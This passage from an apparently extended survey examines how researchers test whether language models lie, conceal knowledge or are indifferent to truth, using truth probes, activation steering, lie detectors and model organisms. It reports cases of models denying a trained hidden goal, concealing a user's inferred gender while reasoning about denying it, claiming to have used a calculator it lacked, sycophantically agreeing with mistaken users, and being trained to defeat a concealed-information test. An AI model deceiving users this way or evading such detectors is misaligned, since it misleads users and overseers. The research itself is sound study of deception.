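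Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad therefore added a third class, "neither", for statements where the model's knowledge supports neither the statement nor its negation strongly enough. Their examples for this class use invented names, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate", much like the fictitious terms in overclaiming tests. They wrote true, false and "neither" statements about cities, medicines and word meanings, in plain and negated forms.

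Their probe, called sAwMIL, also uses every token in a statement instead of only the last. "The city of Riga is in Latvia" isn't true or false until the word "Latvia", so training focuses on the signal from that point on. Training produces three probes, which detect true, false and neither statements, and their scores are combined into three probabilities that add up to 1. Conformal prediction then turns each result into a set of labels that includes the correct one at a chosen rate, such as 90% of the time. A set with both "true" and "false" means the probe couldn't distinguish between them.

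Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad compared this method with five others on 16 models of about 3 to 14 billion parameters. The probes trained only on true and false statements often confidently classified invented statements as true or false, even when they could abstain. When asked directly, the models tended to overuse one answer. Qwen-2.5-14B, for example, answered "false" too often. Of the six methods, the new probe was the most consistent and worked best on subjects it had not been trained on.

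The new probe's directions for "true" and "false" were almost independent, scoring 1.93 on a measure that is 1 for a single line and 2 for full independence. They would have formed a single line if the model represented falsehood as simply the opposite of truth. A statement's low score for truth therefore doesn't show that the model represents it as false, since the model may have no information about it.

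Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad also tested whether these directions affect what a model writes. They cut a sentence off before its ending, as in "The city of Riga is in", pushed the model's internal activity towards or away from truth, and measured the change in the log-probability of the correct ending. Any push might make all words more or less likely, so they also measured the change for a random ending of the same length.

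Suppose a push towards truth raises the log-probability of "Latvia" by .5 and that of the random ending by .1, while a push away from truth lowers them by .4 and .1. The two pushes therefore differ by .9 for "Latvia" and .2 for the random ending, so the effect specific to the correct answer is .7. To compare models, this figure was divided by the scatter remaining in the measurements. With the strongest push, the pooled effect was .439 for the new probe's truth direction and .155 for the simple difference between averages.

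An older probe, TTPD, scored .411, nearly as high as the new one, although it was less accurate and generalized poorly to other subjects. Pushing a model's activations along a direction can therefore change its answers even when that direction does not reliably indicate what the model represents as true.

The third class is the most direct test so far for profile (d), but because it uses invented names, the probe may have learned to recognise unfamiliar names rather than missing information. "The number of stars in the Milky Way is even" contains no unfamiliar words, yet no model could know whether it is true. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad accept that their invented statements are stand-ins, and suggest also using statements about events after a model's training. These would be closer to what a shop's chatbot deals with, since customers often ask when a parcel will arrive.

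The labels for true and false statements are imperfect too, because they come from databases, and a model may have learned something different. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) instead uses the answers a model gives consistently as an ordinary assistant with no reason to lie, and drops questions the model gets wrong. This makes it more likely that the model has learned the answers, but it leaves no examples of sincere mistakes.

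A three-way probe could also help explain why Jung and Gonen's models invented meanings for fictitious terms. If the probe read "neither" while a model was explaining "entermolecule chemistry", the model probably had not mistaken the term for a real field, which would leave guessing and indifference as possible explanations.

### Whether the record is stable

A model's internal record of truth might change easily. In *Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models*, Dies, Maynard and colleagues (2025) studied this in 21 models from the Gemma, Llama, Mistral and Qwen families. They asked each model whether statements such as "The city of Surat is located in India" were true, false or neither, then asked again after showing it 100 other statements. They counted it as a retraction when a model stopped calling a true statement true.

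In some conditions, the 100 statements used invented names, as in "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates." In others, they came from fiction, such as the claim that Bikini Bottom, SpongeBob's cartoon home, is in the Pacific Ocean. The table shows the median retraction rates for two of the three subjects.

| Statements shown first | Cities | Word meanings |
|---|---|---|
| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of the real statements | 51% | 49% |
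| Invented, with spelling patterns like those of the fictional statements | 53% | 67% |
| From fiction | 27% | 34% |
| From fiction, and true within the story | 17% | 29% |

Models therefore often stopped calling a true statement true after reading about places or words that don't exist. They hadn't necessarily judged it false, because "neither true nor false" also counted as a retraction, and a model that has just read 100 statements about nonexistent cities may treat "neither" as the expected answer.

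Dies and colleagues also measured retractions with the three-way probe, and these were much rarer, at below 2% for cities, 4% for medicines and 8% for word meanings. This could mean that the models' records stayed the same while their answers changed. If so, it would be strong evidence that the answers did not depend on the records.

The experiment can't show whether the internal record of truth persists when the list of 100 statements is in the prompt, because the two measurements involved different changes. In the probe version, the models never saw the list before the test statement. The researchers retrained the probe with invented or fictional statements labelled as true, then applied it to activity recorded from each test statement on its own. The low rates mean that relabelling hardly moved the probe's dividing line. To test whether the record persists, researchers would have to run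 the original probe on a statement while the list is in the prompt.

Fifteen of the 21 models retracted statements about rare concepts such as ptomaine, and 12 retracted borderline descriptions such as "A violin is a string." Ten retracted statements with ambiguous names, such as one placing Lima in the United States, which is true of Lima, Ohio. These common themes are exploratory because Dies and colleagues used another language model to suggest them, but they fit the idea that models retract answers most easily where they have little information.

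*Toward a Graded Measure of Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Fitelson and Eliassi-Rad, 2026), a later study, looks for this fragility in the internal activity. It gives the example of a model that supports "Paris is in France" and "Oslo is in Norway" equally strongly. If the model also treats "Oslo is in Sweden" as plausible, its belief about Oslo is less secure. The study's measure adapts the philosopher Hannes Leitgeb's idea that a stable belief should remain probable when one assumes any other statement one doesn't reject.

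For each belief P, the researchers take every other statement x that the model believes or has no view on. They give the model the sentence "Given x, P" and use a probe to estimate how strongly it supports P on that assumption. The stability score is

γ(P) = (number of x for which support for P stays above t) / (number of x)

where t is the lowest probability that the probe gives to anything it classes as a belief. If there are 200 such statements and the belief about Oslo stays above t for 150 of them, its score is .75.

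Across 12 models of 3 to 72 billion parameters, typical scores were .88 for cities, .74 for word meanings and .71 for medicines. The probability a model gave to a statement explained less than half of the variation in stability. Dies and colleagues then challenged the models repeatedly in conversation. Among beliefs with similar probabilities, the less stable ones shifted more on average in 30 of the 36 combinations of model and subject (83.3%). The combinations share statements, so they are not independent tests, but the result suggests that the score contains information about behaviour that a single probability lacks.

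The study also reports more favorable results on coherence than Mendozza and Søgaard's. Dies and colleagues calculated how much they would have to adjust the probabilities for P, x and "Given x, P" to make them consistent. The median adjustment was between .015 and .062, depending on the subject. This test covers only pairs of statements, and it doesn't show whether rewording a statement changes the readings.

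These results matter for bullshitting because a fragile belief can look like indifference. A chatbot that drops a correct answer as soon as a customer objects may be indifferent to which answer is true, or it may have had only weak support for the answer. A stability score measured before the conversation would help to distinguish these explanations.

### What a probe result means for the four profiles

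If a probe correctly separates true from false statements about Chicago's weather, a shop's chatbot probably doesn't have profile (d) on that topic. This result doesn't distinguish among the other three profiles.

Even the conclusion about (d) depends on what the probe measures. *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?* warns that truth probes may track how coherent or likely a statement is. A probe that tracked only how common a claim is would do well on most lists of facts, because true statements tend to be repeated more often. Popular misconceptions and little-known truths would be a better test, because such a probe would tend to misclassify both.

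But if a probe classed a popular misconception as true, either the probe might be detecting how popular a claim is, or the model might sincerely hold the misconception, which is profile (a). If the model consistently rejects the misconception when asked neutral questions, the probe is probably at fault.

Facts that appear only in the prompt avoid much of this difficulty. In Liang and colleagues' shopping scenarios, the same television might have an OLED screen in one version of the product list but not in another. The claim "This television has an OLED screen" is equally common in the training data either way, so a probe that correctly judged it for both versions would have to be using information from the list.

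A failed probe is harder to interpret than a successful one. The researchers may have chosen the wrong layer or token, or the model may store the information in a form that a linear probe can't read. The training statements may also have differed too much from the test statements, as they did when researchers tested early probes on negated statements. Failure is more informative if the same method works on the same model for other subjects. A probe that clearly classified statements as "neither" would be better evidence for profile (d), provided that researchers had checked it on ordinary unknowns as well as invented names.

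A capable model is unlikely to have profile (d) on every topic, because a record of what is true helps it predict text. Herrmann and Levinstein compare this to evolution, which selected humans for leaving descendants, not for believing truths, yet people track the truth about many things. A model's correct answers to thousands of varied factual questions would also be hard to explain if nothing inside it distinguished right answers from wrong ones.

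This argument applies only where the training data or the prompt gives the model something to learn from, and where learning it improves the output. Researchers who want to know whether a shop's chatbot is making up a delivery date therefore have to test it on deliveries, because they can't infer the answer from a good result on cities.

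## Whether what a model says depends on its record of truth

If a probe finds a record of Chicago's weather in a shop's chatbot, the chatbot may be reporting that record, using it to mislead the customer, or ignoring it. To tell which, researchers can change the record and see whether the reply changes, and in which direction. Stokke and Fallis's test depends on what Louise, the umbrella seller, would have said if she had believed the opposite. Researchers can't change Louise's beliefs to find out, but they can try changing a language model's record.

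Suppose researchers change the chatbot's record from a dry season to a wet one. The table shows what should happen to the chatbot's reply when Tom asks about the weather.

| Profile | Reply with a dry record | Reply after the change to a wet record |
|---|---|---|
| (a) Sincere | It is usually dry | It usually rains |
| (b) Conceals, and wants Tom to be wrong | It usually rains | It is usually dry |
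| (b) Conceals, and wants to sell an umbrella | It usually rains | It usually rains, now with rainfall figures |
| (c) Does not use its record | It usually rains | It usually rains, in the same words |
| (d) Has no record | Nothing to change | Nothing to change |

The umbrella seller in the third row is the hardest to identify, because the truth suits it in a wet season. Its main claim stays the same, and only the details can reveal it. If it uses one sentence all year, its replies are identical to those of (c). Researchers could then check whether the probabilities of the words shift even though the sentence doesn't. They could also choose a task in which a concealer has to change its answer. Suppose they tell a model to name a wrong capital for Australia, and it says "Sydney". If they change its record so that Sydney is the capital, a concealing model should stop saying "Sydney", while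 an indifferent one should say it as often as before.

An unchanged reply is informative only if the model's record really changed, so researchers also need to ask a neutral question. If the same change switches the neutral answer from "dry" to "wet" but leaves the sales pitch as it was, the pitch probably doesn't depend on the record. If neither changes, the researchers may not have altered the record.

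The easiest way to change a model's record is to edit the facts in the prompt, as *Machine Bullshit* did with its product lists. But new words in a prompt can also affect the reply directly, whatever the model takes to be true. Another way is to train the model on invented documents that present a false claim as true. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that this sometimes implants the belief and sometimes doesn't, especially if the claim is implausible. In *Believe It or Not* (2025), however, such training shifted models' beliefs even when the documents carried a notice that they were false. The most direct method is to alter the model's internal activity while it produces the reply.

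### When a probe and an answer disagree

Early work on truth probes found that a model's answer sometimes contradicted the probe, and some researchers compared this to deception. In *Cognitive Dissonance*, Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) looked for other explanations. They tested two small models, GPT2-XL and GPT-J, on three sets of two-choice questions. In their example, a model asked whether the singer Sting is a police officer gives "yes" a probability of 70%, while the probe gives that answer a 10% chance of being correct.

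Liu and colleagues sorted the disagreements by how confident the answer and the probe were. They used "confabulation" for cases in which the model was confidently wrong and the probe was unsure. In other cases, the probe did better on some questions and the model's answers did better on others. They reserved "deception", in quotation marks, for cases in which the probe was confidently right and the answer confidently wrong. They say even these cases are not enough to show that a model believes one thing and chooses to say another.

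Only one of the three sets, a collection of true and false claims called CREAK, produced many cases of "deception". The models' own answers on this set were right 50% to 51% of the time, close to chance, while the probes were right 63.5% and 71.0% of the time. The models may have handled the prompt badly, and Liu and colleagues thought a better prompt could change the result. The probes also made many errors on this set.

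The comparison also favoured the probes because they had learned from many labelled examples, while the models answered without any. When Liu and colleagues trained GPT2-XL on correct answers, it beat the probe on two of the three sets. Combining the probe's estimate with the model's answer also worked better than the probe alone in four of six comparisons, so the answers contained information that the probe had missed. The probe and the answer can therefore disagree because both are imperfect estimates, even if the model isn't hiding anything. Today's models are far more capable and may lie more often, but a mismatch alone still doesn't show whether a model is lying.

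### Three calculations inside Claude 3.5 Haiku

Researchers can sometimes trace how a model arrived at its answer. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) did this for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small Anthropic model. They built an approximate copy of the model out of parts called features, many of which correspond to recognisable concepts such as "Texas" or the number 5. For a given prompt, they mapped how the features influenced one another and the answer. They then suppressed some of these features in the original model to see whether the answer changed as the map predicted.

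Lindsey and colleagues compared three problems in which the model wrote out its reasoning. The first required the square root of 0.64, and the map showed the model working out the square root of 64. The second required the cosine of 23,423, which the model can't calculate directly. It claimed to have used a calculator, although it didn't have one, and the map showed no sign of a calculation. They call this bullshitting in Frankfurt's sense. The third required the same cosine, but the user said he had worked out the final answer by hand and got 4. The final answer was meant to be 5 times the cosine, so the model divided 4 by 5 and gave the cosine as 0.8.

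When Lindsey and colleagues suppressed the features for 4, 5 and division by 5, the model's reply moved away from 0.8. When they varied the answer that the user suggested, the model's reasoning always ended at the user's number in the cosine problem and at the correct answer in the square root problem.

If 23,423 is in radians, its cosine is about 0.76, so the model's answer of 0.8 was quite close. Frankfurt's point about counterfeits applies here, because the fault lies in how the model produced the number.

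This case separates sincere calculation (a) from invention without a record (d). The model couldn't work out the cosine, so it probably had no correct value to conceal or ignore. The case therefore doesn't show that tracing can separate (b) from (c). Testing that would require a question that the model can answer correctly but answers wrongly.

The demonstration is also small. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they have tried, and they chose to present cases that worked. The copy captures only part of the original model, so the model may have done a calculation that the copy doesn't show. For example, it might have favoured certain digits because the cosine of a random number is most often close to 1 or −1. The map also doesn't show why the model used the user's answer.

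### Silencing the signal that a user is wrong

Pandey (2026), in *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, studied questions that models can often answer. If a model agrees with a user who thinks that Sydney is the capital of Australia, it may have missed the error, or detected it and agreed anyway. Pandey ranked attention heads by how much their output differed between users with wrong opinions and users with right ones, then ranked them again by how much it differed between false and true statements on other subjects. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, 13 heads appeared in the top 15 of both rankings, where chance would produce about one. Across twelve models, the two rankings shared between 40% and 87% of their top heads.

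Silencing the shared heads in Gemma raised its rate of agreement with mistaken users from 28% to 81%, but its accuracy in judging isolated statements hardly changed, from 69% to 70%. Gemma could apparently still distinguish true statements from false ones, but this no longer stopped it from agreeing with mistaken users. This is good evidence that its corrections had depended on an internal signal about truth, as a sincere speaker's should.

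This result is weaker evidence for Pandey's main conclusion, that models which give in to a user have registered the error. The extra 53 percentage points of agreement come from cases in which Gemma would otherwise have corrected the user, so they don't show what happened in the 28% where it already agreed. Pandey identified the signal from an average over many prompts, and Gemma resisted most mistaken users, so the signal could have been weak or missing when Gemma gave in. Comparing the signal's strength when Gemma gave in and when it resisted would be a more direct test. If the signal was just as strong when Gemma gave in, and Gemma would have agreed as readily with a user who was right, (c) would fit better than (b).

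A comparison of two versions of Llama suggests that training can change how much a model uses such a signal. Meta retrained Llama 3.1 70B to make Llama 3.3 70B, and agreement with mistaken users fell from 39% to 3.5%. The number of shared heads changed little, from 57 to 51 of the top 72. But erasing the direction in the model's activity that separates wrong opinions from right ones raised agreement by 27 points in the newer model, compared with 10.5 in the older one. The newer model's answers seem to depend more on the signal, which the older model already had.

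*Can LLMs Lie?* intervened on the parts of a model that produce lies instead of on its record of truth. Its researchers looked for attention heads that Llama 3.1 8B needed to lie when told to. Silencing 12 of the model's 1,024 heads reduced its wrong answers to about the level of its ordinary mistakes. The model had called Jeff Bezos a line cook, but with 20 heads silenced, it described him as the founder of Amazon.

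The right answer was therefore still available when the model was told to lie. But the heads may have carried the instruction to lie. If so, a model that was making up answers without regard to the truth would also have gone back to answering correctly. To separate (b) from (c), researchers would have to keep the instruction and change what the model takes to be true.

### Why changing the activity can mislead

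A direction that distinguishes true statements from false ones may not be the one a model uses when it answers. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, tested this on 1,024 factual questions. For each, they paired the correct answer with a wrong one of the same type, such as another person's name. They then pushed Llama 3.1 8B's activity along different truth directions and measured the change in

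log P(correct answer) − log P(wrong answer)

Directions specific to one kind of truth, such as facts about the world, raised this difference by .05 on average, making the correct answer about 5% more likely relative to the wrong one. A general direction, trained on many kinds of truth together, lowered the difference by .07, making the correct answer about 7% less likely relative to the wrong one. Yet in the larger Llama 3.3 70B, such general directions classified statements well in every subject. If researchers pushed a chatbot along the general direction and its sales pitch stayed the same, they couldn't conclude that the pitch was independent of the truth.

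The direction in which a reply changes can also mislead. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026), researchers pushed models along a factuality direction and asked them about chakras. The push had opposite effects in an empty prompt and after a long conversation. A reply that moves against the record is supposed to identify a concealer, so someone could mistake this reversal for lying. The neutral question should therefore come at the same point in the conversation as the sales pitch, in a separate run.

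Even a change in the expected direction doesn't prove that the model normally works that way. *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (2026) warns that an intervention can produce the right output through computation that doesn't occur when the model runs undisturbed. *Training-Free Interventions for Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2026) recommends controls that include paraphrases of the same fact and equally strong pushes in random directions. If random pushes change the sales pitch just as much, the effect isn't specific to truth.

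### Two models that give the same denial

Other researchers train probes to detect lies as a model tells them. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) try to detect knowing falsehoods, which they define as statements in the model's final response that the model believes to be false. They accept any of three kinds of evidence for that belief: the conversation contains clear evidence for the opposite, the model gives the opposite answer when it isn't under pressure, or its training required it to learn the opposite. A knowing falsehood can turn out to be true if the model's belief is wrong, but a misleading statement that the model believes is true doesn't count.

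Hollinsworth and colleagues' most telling comparison is between two models that both deny having the same hidden goal. Only one was trained to pursue that goal, so its denial is a lie and the other's is honest. The researchers removed the written reasoning, which left nothing in the text to show which model was lying. A probe of the models' internal activity still gave a lie a higher score than an honest denial 99.5% of the time. With a fixed cutoff, it caught 94% of the lies and wrongly flagged 3% of the honest denials.

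The two models had different training, so the probe might have responded partly to how familiar each model was with the goal. But the probe was trained mainly on conversations in which a statement contradicted earlier evidence, which makes that explanation less likely. The result is strong evidence that a probe can detect something about a denial that can't be found in its wording. It doesn't show whether the lying model used its knowledge of the goal to compose the denial or would have denied any goal in the same way.

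### Misleading truths

Because lie probes are meant to detect false statements, they may miss a speaker who misleads with true ones. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, gives the example of Samuel Bronston, who was asked in court whether he had ever had a Swiss bank account. He replied that his company had once had one in Zurich, which was true but falsely suggested that he had never had a personal account.

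Berger wrote 97 questions, each with an honest answer, a false answer and an answer that was misleading but not false. For a question about what hippos eat, the misleading answer was about the prey of African predators. He told three models to deceive without lying and gave them two examples. Gemma 2 9B chose the misleading answer 74 times and Llama 3.1 8B chose it 67 times. Mistral 7B chose it only 22 times and usually gave the honest answer.

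Berger then trained truth probes on about 6,000 true and false statements and ran them on the three answers to each question. He trained one set of probes on plain statements and another on statements that followed a question in a short dialogue. The table shows how often each probe classed an answer as false.

| Model and training of the probe | Lies | Misleading truths | Honest answers |
|---|---|---|---|
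| Llama, plain statements | 83.5% | 53.6% | 22.7% |
| Mistral, plain statements | 79.4% | 56.7% | 27.8% |
| Gemma, plain statements | 83.5% | 47.4% | 17.5% |
| Llama, dialogues | 83.5% | 74.2% | 7.2% |
| Mistral, dialogues | 64.9% | 82.5% | 18.6% |
| Gemma, dialogues | 80.4% | 63.9% | 5.2% |

The probes trained on plain statements detected lies much more often than misleading truths in all three models. Training on dialogues narrowed the gap, and Berger suggests that these probes may have detected deceptiveness as well as falsehood.

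A simpler explanation is that the probes picked up on irrelevance. A remark about predators is an odd reply to a question about hippos, even if nobody means to mislead. Mistral's dialogue probe flagged misleading truths more often than lies, which would be unexpected if it were detecting falsehood. Running the probes on irrelevant answers that don't mislead would help test this explanation. Mistral's probes were also poor at their basic task, with 61% to 66% accuracy on new statements, compared with about 90% for Llama's.

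Berger tested the probes on prewritten answers, so the experiment shows how the models represent misleading sentences but not the process that leads them to produce one. Still, it confirms that a model may be concealing something even when a lie probe detects nothing. Such a probe could well miss the politician who gave true but irrelevant answers about the Supreme Court, or a chatbot that palters.

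Berger proposes training probes to read a model's representation of what its listener believes. These probes could help separate (b) from (c), because a chatbot that conceals the weather from Tom needs some representation of what he will conclude about it. An indifferent speaker like Frankfurt's orator may need to represent only what the crowd thinks of him.

### What a lie probe should show for an indifferent speaker

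Suppose a chatbot tells every customer that it always rains in Chicago, whether it has recorded the season as wet or dry. If that record is active while the chatbot speaks, a lie probe should fire in a dry season and not in a wet one. The probe alone can't distinguish this chatbot from one that conceals dry weather to sell umbrellas, because that chatbot also says something false only when the season is dry.

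The record may also be inactive while the model speaks. A person who recites a sales pitch from habit might know it is false but not think about that while talking. A model could likewise answer correctly when asked about the weather, yet show no sign of the answer in its activity when it gives the pitch. The probe would then detect nothing in either season, and the chatbot would look sincere.

Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, raise the related worry that a model trained to make false statements may have learned them as a reflex, with nothing inside it that marks them as false. They count a false statement as a lie only if the model holds the contrary belief in the situation where it makes the statement. This rule is sensible for evaluating lie detectors, but it excludes indifferent speakers whose record of truth is inactive.

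Ying and colleagues' work on sycophancy may be the closest thing to a test on such speakers. They asked Llama 3.3 70B science and mathematics questions, then asked again after a user who claimed expertise had suggested an answer. Probes trained on ordinary truths could barely distinguish cases where the model switched to the user's answer from cases where it kept its own. The probes ranked pairs of the two correctly only about 55% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

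This could mean that the model had stopped consulting its record, or that it had trusted the expert and sincerely changed its mind, which is reasonable on a hard question. Ying and colleagues prefer a third explanation, that the model represents sycophantic falsehoods differently from other falsehoods, because a probe trained on all the kinds together detected them well. Pandey's results suggest otherwise. In three of his models, probes trained on sycophancy also detected ordinary false statements fairly well, scoring .83 to .85, where .5 is chance. In a fourth, the score was only .61. Whether a standard probe can find the signal may therefore depend on the model and the questions.

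No published study appears to have tested a lie probe on a model that other evidence had shown to be indifferent to truth. Studies of lie probes usually sort statements by whether the model believes them, which groups models that conceal their beliefs with models that are indifferent to truth. To separate the two, researchers could first confirm that a probe fires during the false sales pitch, then change the record of the weather and see whether the pitch changes along with the neutral answer.

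## Checking the tests on models whose state is known

Truth-indifference depends on what a model would have said if it had taken something else to be true, so researchers can't observe it directly. Psychologists have the same problem with traits such as depression. One solution is the known-groups method, in which they give a new questionnaire to people with and without a diagnosis and check whether the scores differ as expected. With language models, researchers can create the groups themselves by training a model to have a particular trait. They call the result a model organism, after the animals that biologists breed for experiments.

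Validating a test of truth-indifference would require at least three versions of the same model: one that has learned certain facts and hides them, one that has learned the same facts but makes claims without regard to them, and one that never learned them. An honest version would serve as a control. A test that gave the first two versions the same score might still detect falsehoods well, but it wouldn't measure indifference.

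Researchers have built many models that hide facts and several that have lost them, but no one appears to have published a model shown to ignore facts it still holds.

### Hidden facts and lost facts

*A Lie Detector Test for Language Models* (Dingeto, 2026) comes closest to a known-groups test. It copies the Concealed Information Test, in which an examiner shows a suspect a true detail of a crime among plausible alternatives and checks whether the suspect responds more strongly to the true one.

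Dingeto started with multiple-choice questions that a model could answer. For each option, x is the list of numbers in the model's activity at the option's last token. The average difference between x for the right option and x for the wrong ones gives a direction, w. On a new question, each option gets the score

r = x · w

and the highest-scoring option is the one the model recognises as correct. To flag concealment, Dingeto takes the highest score and subtracts the score of the option the model chose. Suppose four options score 2.0, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. If the model chooses the second, the difference is 1.7, which suggests that it recognised the first option and passed it over. If the scores were 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.3, the same choice would give a difference of only 0.1, because the model barely recognises any of the options.

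The table shows roughly how often the highest-scoring option was correct, where chance is 25%. The figure was 85% for both Gemma and Qwen before unlearning, which is further training meant to remove knowledge, in this case of dangerous science.

| Model | Answers it hides or has lost | Answers it never knew |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 9B, trained to answer wrongly unless it sees a trigger | 85% | 30% |
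| Gemma 2 9B, trained to need a password | 93% | About 30% |
| Gemma 2 9B, after unlearning | 39% | 35% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B, after unlearning (biology) | 36% | 35% |

This is good evidence that a test can distinguish a hidden answer from a missing one, which separates profile (d) from the others. Like a truth probe, though, the test doesn't separate concealment from indifference. Unlearning is also only a stand-in for never having learned something. The method can't distinguish the two, and a little further training can bring some unlearned knowledge back. When Dingeto trained a model to defeat the method, recognition fell to the level of unknown questions, although the model could still answer when given the trigger.

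Models that hide knowledge can also differ from honest ones in ways unrelated to hiding. Ashok, Armstrong and May (2026), in *Seamless Deception*, made models conceal a topic such as athletes or wars, then trained classifiers to recognise these models from short stories on unrelated subjects. Accuracy was 98% for models trained to conceal and 63% for models instructed to, compared with 50% by chance. But the training had also made the models less fluent and more repetitive, so the classifiers may have detected that damage instead of concealment. The classifiers did no better than chance on larger models instructed to conceal, including Llama 3 70B and GPT-5. However, the stories didn't require the hidden knowledge, so the models had nothing to conceal while they wrote.

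*When Lie Detectors Learn Model Identity*, by Lin, Bernabeu-Perez and colleagues, tested a detector for sandbagging, which is deliberate underperformance. The detector caught 89% of cases when the evaluation mixed several models, but only 2% when the deceptive and honest texts came from the same model, because it had learned to recognise which model was writing. All the organisms in a comparison, including the honest one, therefore need the same starting model and a similar amount of training.

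### Whether a trained liar believes otherwise

Cooney and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute surveyed seven families of existing model organisms and found limited evidence that most of them believed the opposite of what they said. They then built 13 new ones from two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One type acts as though the user is female. It used the feminine form "allée" when a user asked it to translate "Yesterday I went to the bakery" into French. But when asked directly, it denied having any information about the user's gender, although it wrote in its reasoning that it knew and should deny it.

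This is one of the clearest available examples of profile (b), because the model uses the information in one task and refers to it when deciding to withhold it in another. The gender organisms built on the newer Qwen model also acted on the belief in 78% of new situations that Cooney and colleagues had kept out of training.

Lie detectors that worked on instructed lies did much worse on these organisms. Cooney and colleagues measured balanced accuracy, the average of the share of lies detected and the share of honest statements correctly classified as honest. Chance is .50. The median for a standard probe of internal activity fell from .85 on instructed lies to .52 on the organisms. For a probe that read the model's activity as it answered "did you lie?", the median fell from .81 to .65. A language model that read the organisms' written reasoning scored .82, but this detector had an advantage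 because Cooney and colleagues kept only cases in which that reasoning revealed the belief.

They also point out a circularity. To show that an organism believes the opposite of what it says, researchers have to detect its lie by some method. The test can therefore include only organisms whose lies are already detectable, which leaves out the lies that are hardest to detect.

Basani, Tan and Li warn in *Brittle model organisms obstructs deception elicitation work* that auditing methods which train a model organism further may erase the deception they are supposed to measure. The audit then looks like a success because the model has stopped lying.

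### A model that ignores what it knows

The closest thing to a model organism that is indifferent to truth comes from *Models don't seem to be dishonest in the way humans are* (Africa and Pfau, 2026). Africa and Pfau gave Qwen 2.5 32B blog posts and told it to commit to an answer about the author's gender and argue for it. They sampled 16 answers for each post, had another model rate how persuasive each one was regardless of whether it was correct, and kept persuasive answers that were wrong.

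Before the model began to reason, a probe of its activity identified the right gender for 74% of the 34 retained answers. With so few answers, the true rate could be anywhere from about 57% to 85%, all above the 50% expected from guessing. The model therefore probably had information that its answers contradicted.

Training on these answers made the model slant its replies somewhat more on questions about Chinese state censorship but didn't make it lie more on MASK. In Africa and Pfau's other experiments, training on right answers and training on wrong ones had nearly the same effects. They conclude that a gap between what a model knows and what it says isn't enough to produce general dishonesty.

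To train a model to be indifferent to truth, like Frankfurt's bullshitter, researchers would have to keep the most persuasive answer to each post, whether it was right or wrong. If they kept only wrong answers, the model could learn to avoid the truth instead of ignoring it. The shop assistant in *Machine Bullshit* had a somewhat similar reward, since its training favoured whatever pleased the customer, but its claims still depended partly on the product list.

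A simpler model organism might be a chatbot trained to tell every traveller to buy an umbrella, whether their destination is wet or dry. If researchers changed the weather report in its prompt, its answers to neutral questions about the weather should change, but its sales pitch should not. The pitch might be only a reflex, in which case the chatbot would not count as a liar under Cooney and colleagues' rule. It could still count as an indifferent speaker, as long as it still holds the facts about the weather.

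### Why it is hard to label a case as deception

In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (November 2025), Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued that researchers lack examples of deception they can label with confidence. They focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in order to achieve something. Labelling it requires a claim about what the model believes and intends.

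They use animal and human examples to illustrate the problem. A stick insect misleads predators with its body and can't stop doing so. A dog that whines at the door as if it needed the toilet, then plays in the garden, may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. A poker player bluffs because of what she expects her opponent to conclude. An experimenter can test the dog by having its owner act sceptical and watching whether the dog changes its approach. Observers also have a fair idea of what animals want, so they can infer beliefs from actions. With a language model, both the goal and the belief are uncertain, and many combinations of the two could explain the same answer.

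Role-play adds another difficulty. In one MASK case, the model plays a secret service agent whom the president asks about a possible security breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply with "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", then assured him that everything was secure. It may have treated the prompt as a request for fiction, in which case the model wasn't lying, even though its character was.

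A prompt can also change what a model takes to be true. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, and then had great difficulty getting it to say otherwise, but it almost always dropped its MASK roles when they told it to stop role-playing. The same false statement about a model's identity could therefore be a lie, a performance or a sincere mistake.

Models trained to lie often confess when asked whether they just lied. Smith and colleagues take this as a sign that the models' deception isn't very strategic. It also means that a sophisticated detector adds little to simply asking the model. Researchers can train a model to keep up its denials, but then it is harder to show that the model holds the belief it denies. Smith and colleagues suggest using beliefs that affect more than what the model asserts, as in the gender organisms.

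In *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026) found something similar without training models to lie. They pressured models to say false things, then asked whether the conversation contained a lie. Qwen3-235B ranked a lie above an honest answer 98% to 99% of the time, while smaller models did little better than chance. As with GPT-4o's later verdicts on its own MASK answers, a confession doesn't distinguish (b) from (c).

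About a quarter of Hopkins and colleagues' labels changed when another language model reviewed the cases with full information. In some cases, a star marked a wrong option, and the tested model chose that option and gave a plausible reason that didn't mention the star. Hopkins and colleagues had counted this as lying about its reasoning, but they suggest that the model may have had no access to the real cause of its choice. If so, it concealed nothing, and its explanation was closer to profile (d).

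These problems have partial answers. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports that earlier probes fail on falsehoods told in role-play, and introduces one that correctly separates true from false statements in role-play. It treats such falsehoods as worth catching whatever the model's reason, since users see the same wrong content. A researcher who replied to *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* on the forum LessWrong agreed that these problems slow progress, but remained optimistic. Smith and colleagues don't consider them insurmountable either, and recommend studying models that carry out tasks, because a model's actions can contradict its words.

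Truth-indifference should be easier to label than strategic deception in one respect, because researchers do not have to establish whether the model means to deceive anyone. They still have to establish what the model takes to be true and whether its statements depend on that.

### Measuring two traits by two methods

Even with reliable labels, a test could sort the models correctly for the wrong reason. In 1959 the psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske proposed measuring several traits by several methods and putting all the correlations in one table. Scores for the same trait should agree across methods, and more closely than scores for different traits measured by the same method.

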